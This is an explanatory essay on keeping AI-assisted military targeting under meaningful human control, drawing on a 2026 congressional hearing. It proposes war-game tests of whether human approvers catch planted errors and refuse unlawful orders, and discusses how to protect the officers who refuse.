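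The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held a hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), on 16 September 2026. The commission is a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives that examines human rights but can't pass legislation. The hearing notice listed the "erosion of meaningful human control" among the concerns. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told Congress that day that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control.

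The five witnesses were Feldstein, Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA, Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch, Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance, and Joe Chapa, an ethics researcher at the University of Massachusetts Boston. In June, Human Rights Watch had warned in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) that protection for civilians could gradually weaken as governments come to treat a machine's probabilities as a substitute for legal judgement.

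The evidence on automation bias supports the witnesses' general warning. It is harder to say how far that warning applies to current American practice, and the witnesses included nobody from Central Command or Palantir who might have known. Legislators could ask the Pentagon for three figures: the error rate in a random sample of recommendations, the share of recommendations that approvers refuse, and the share of deliberately planted mistakes that they catch. The figures might have to stay classified because an enemy could exploit them, but the armed services committees could see them in private.

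### Testing refusal of an unlawful order

Planted errors test whether an approver can tell that a file is wrong, but not whether she would refuse an unlawful order when the file is right. A team that catches every planted error might still approve force against an accurate list of peaceful protesters.

*The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) explains that in British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether the force could lawfully strike, and a policy adviser considers whether it should. A lawful strike on the right man may still split a coalition or turn a friendly town against the army. Each question an approver faces needs its own test cases, because someone who is good at noticing outdated photographs may still give in to pressure from a colonel.

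An otherwise ordinary war game could include accurate files and an unlawful order. A commander might tell the cell to hit shipwrecked survivors again, or to detain opposition legislators. The order would have to come from the usual person through the usual channel. Observers would record who objected and how soon, whether anyone called a lawyer, and whether the refusal stopped the action or the commander found another officer to approve it. The exercise also needs harsh but lawful orders, so that a person who refuses everything doesn't get a perfect score.

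Given Milgram's results, researchers could vary the conditions by giving the same order face to face or by message, and to an approver who is alone or has just seen two colleagues refuse. They could also finally test whether people find it harder to refuse a machine's recommendation once their own commander has endorsed it.

Such exercises are limited because participants may guess that the order is a test, and nobody in a war game risks prison or a career. Deceiving participants can also cause distress. They should therefore agree beforehand to exercises that may include unlawful orders, without knowing when, and get a full explanation afterwards.

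Some evidence suggests that practice helps. Christopher Warner and colleagues, in *Effectiveness of Battlefield-Ethics Training During Combat Deployment* (2011), surveyed American soldiers in Iraq before and after their leaders used film clips to discuss ethical problems with them. Afterwards, the soldiers reported less misconduct and said they were more willing to report it in others. But the study had no untrained comparison group and relied on what soldiers said about themselves.

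Armies have usually cared more about making sure people obey than about whether they can refuse. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training to launch American nuclear missiles, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The air force took him off the course and later discharged him. It had a reason, since a deterrent may fail if an enemy thinks the crews will hesitate, but everyone else on the course could see what happened to him for asking.

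A commander planning to give an unlawful order could use the results of an exercise to identify officers who had refused one and leave them out. An inspector outside the chain of command should therefore hold the individual results and give commanders only unit-wide figures, and only for units large enough that nobody can work out who refused.
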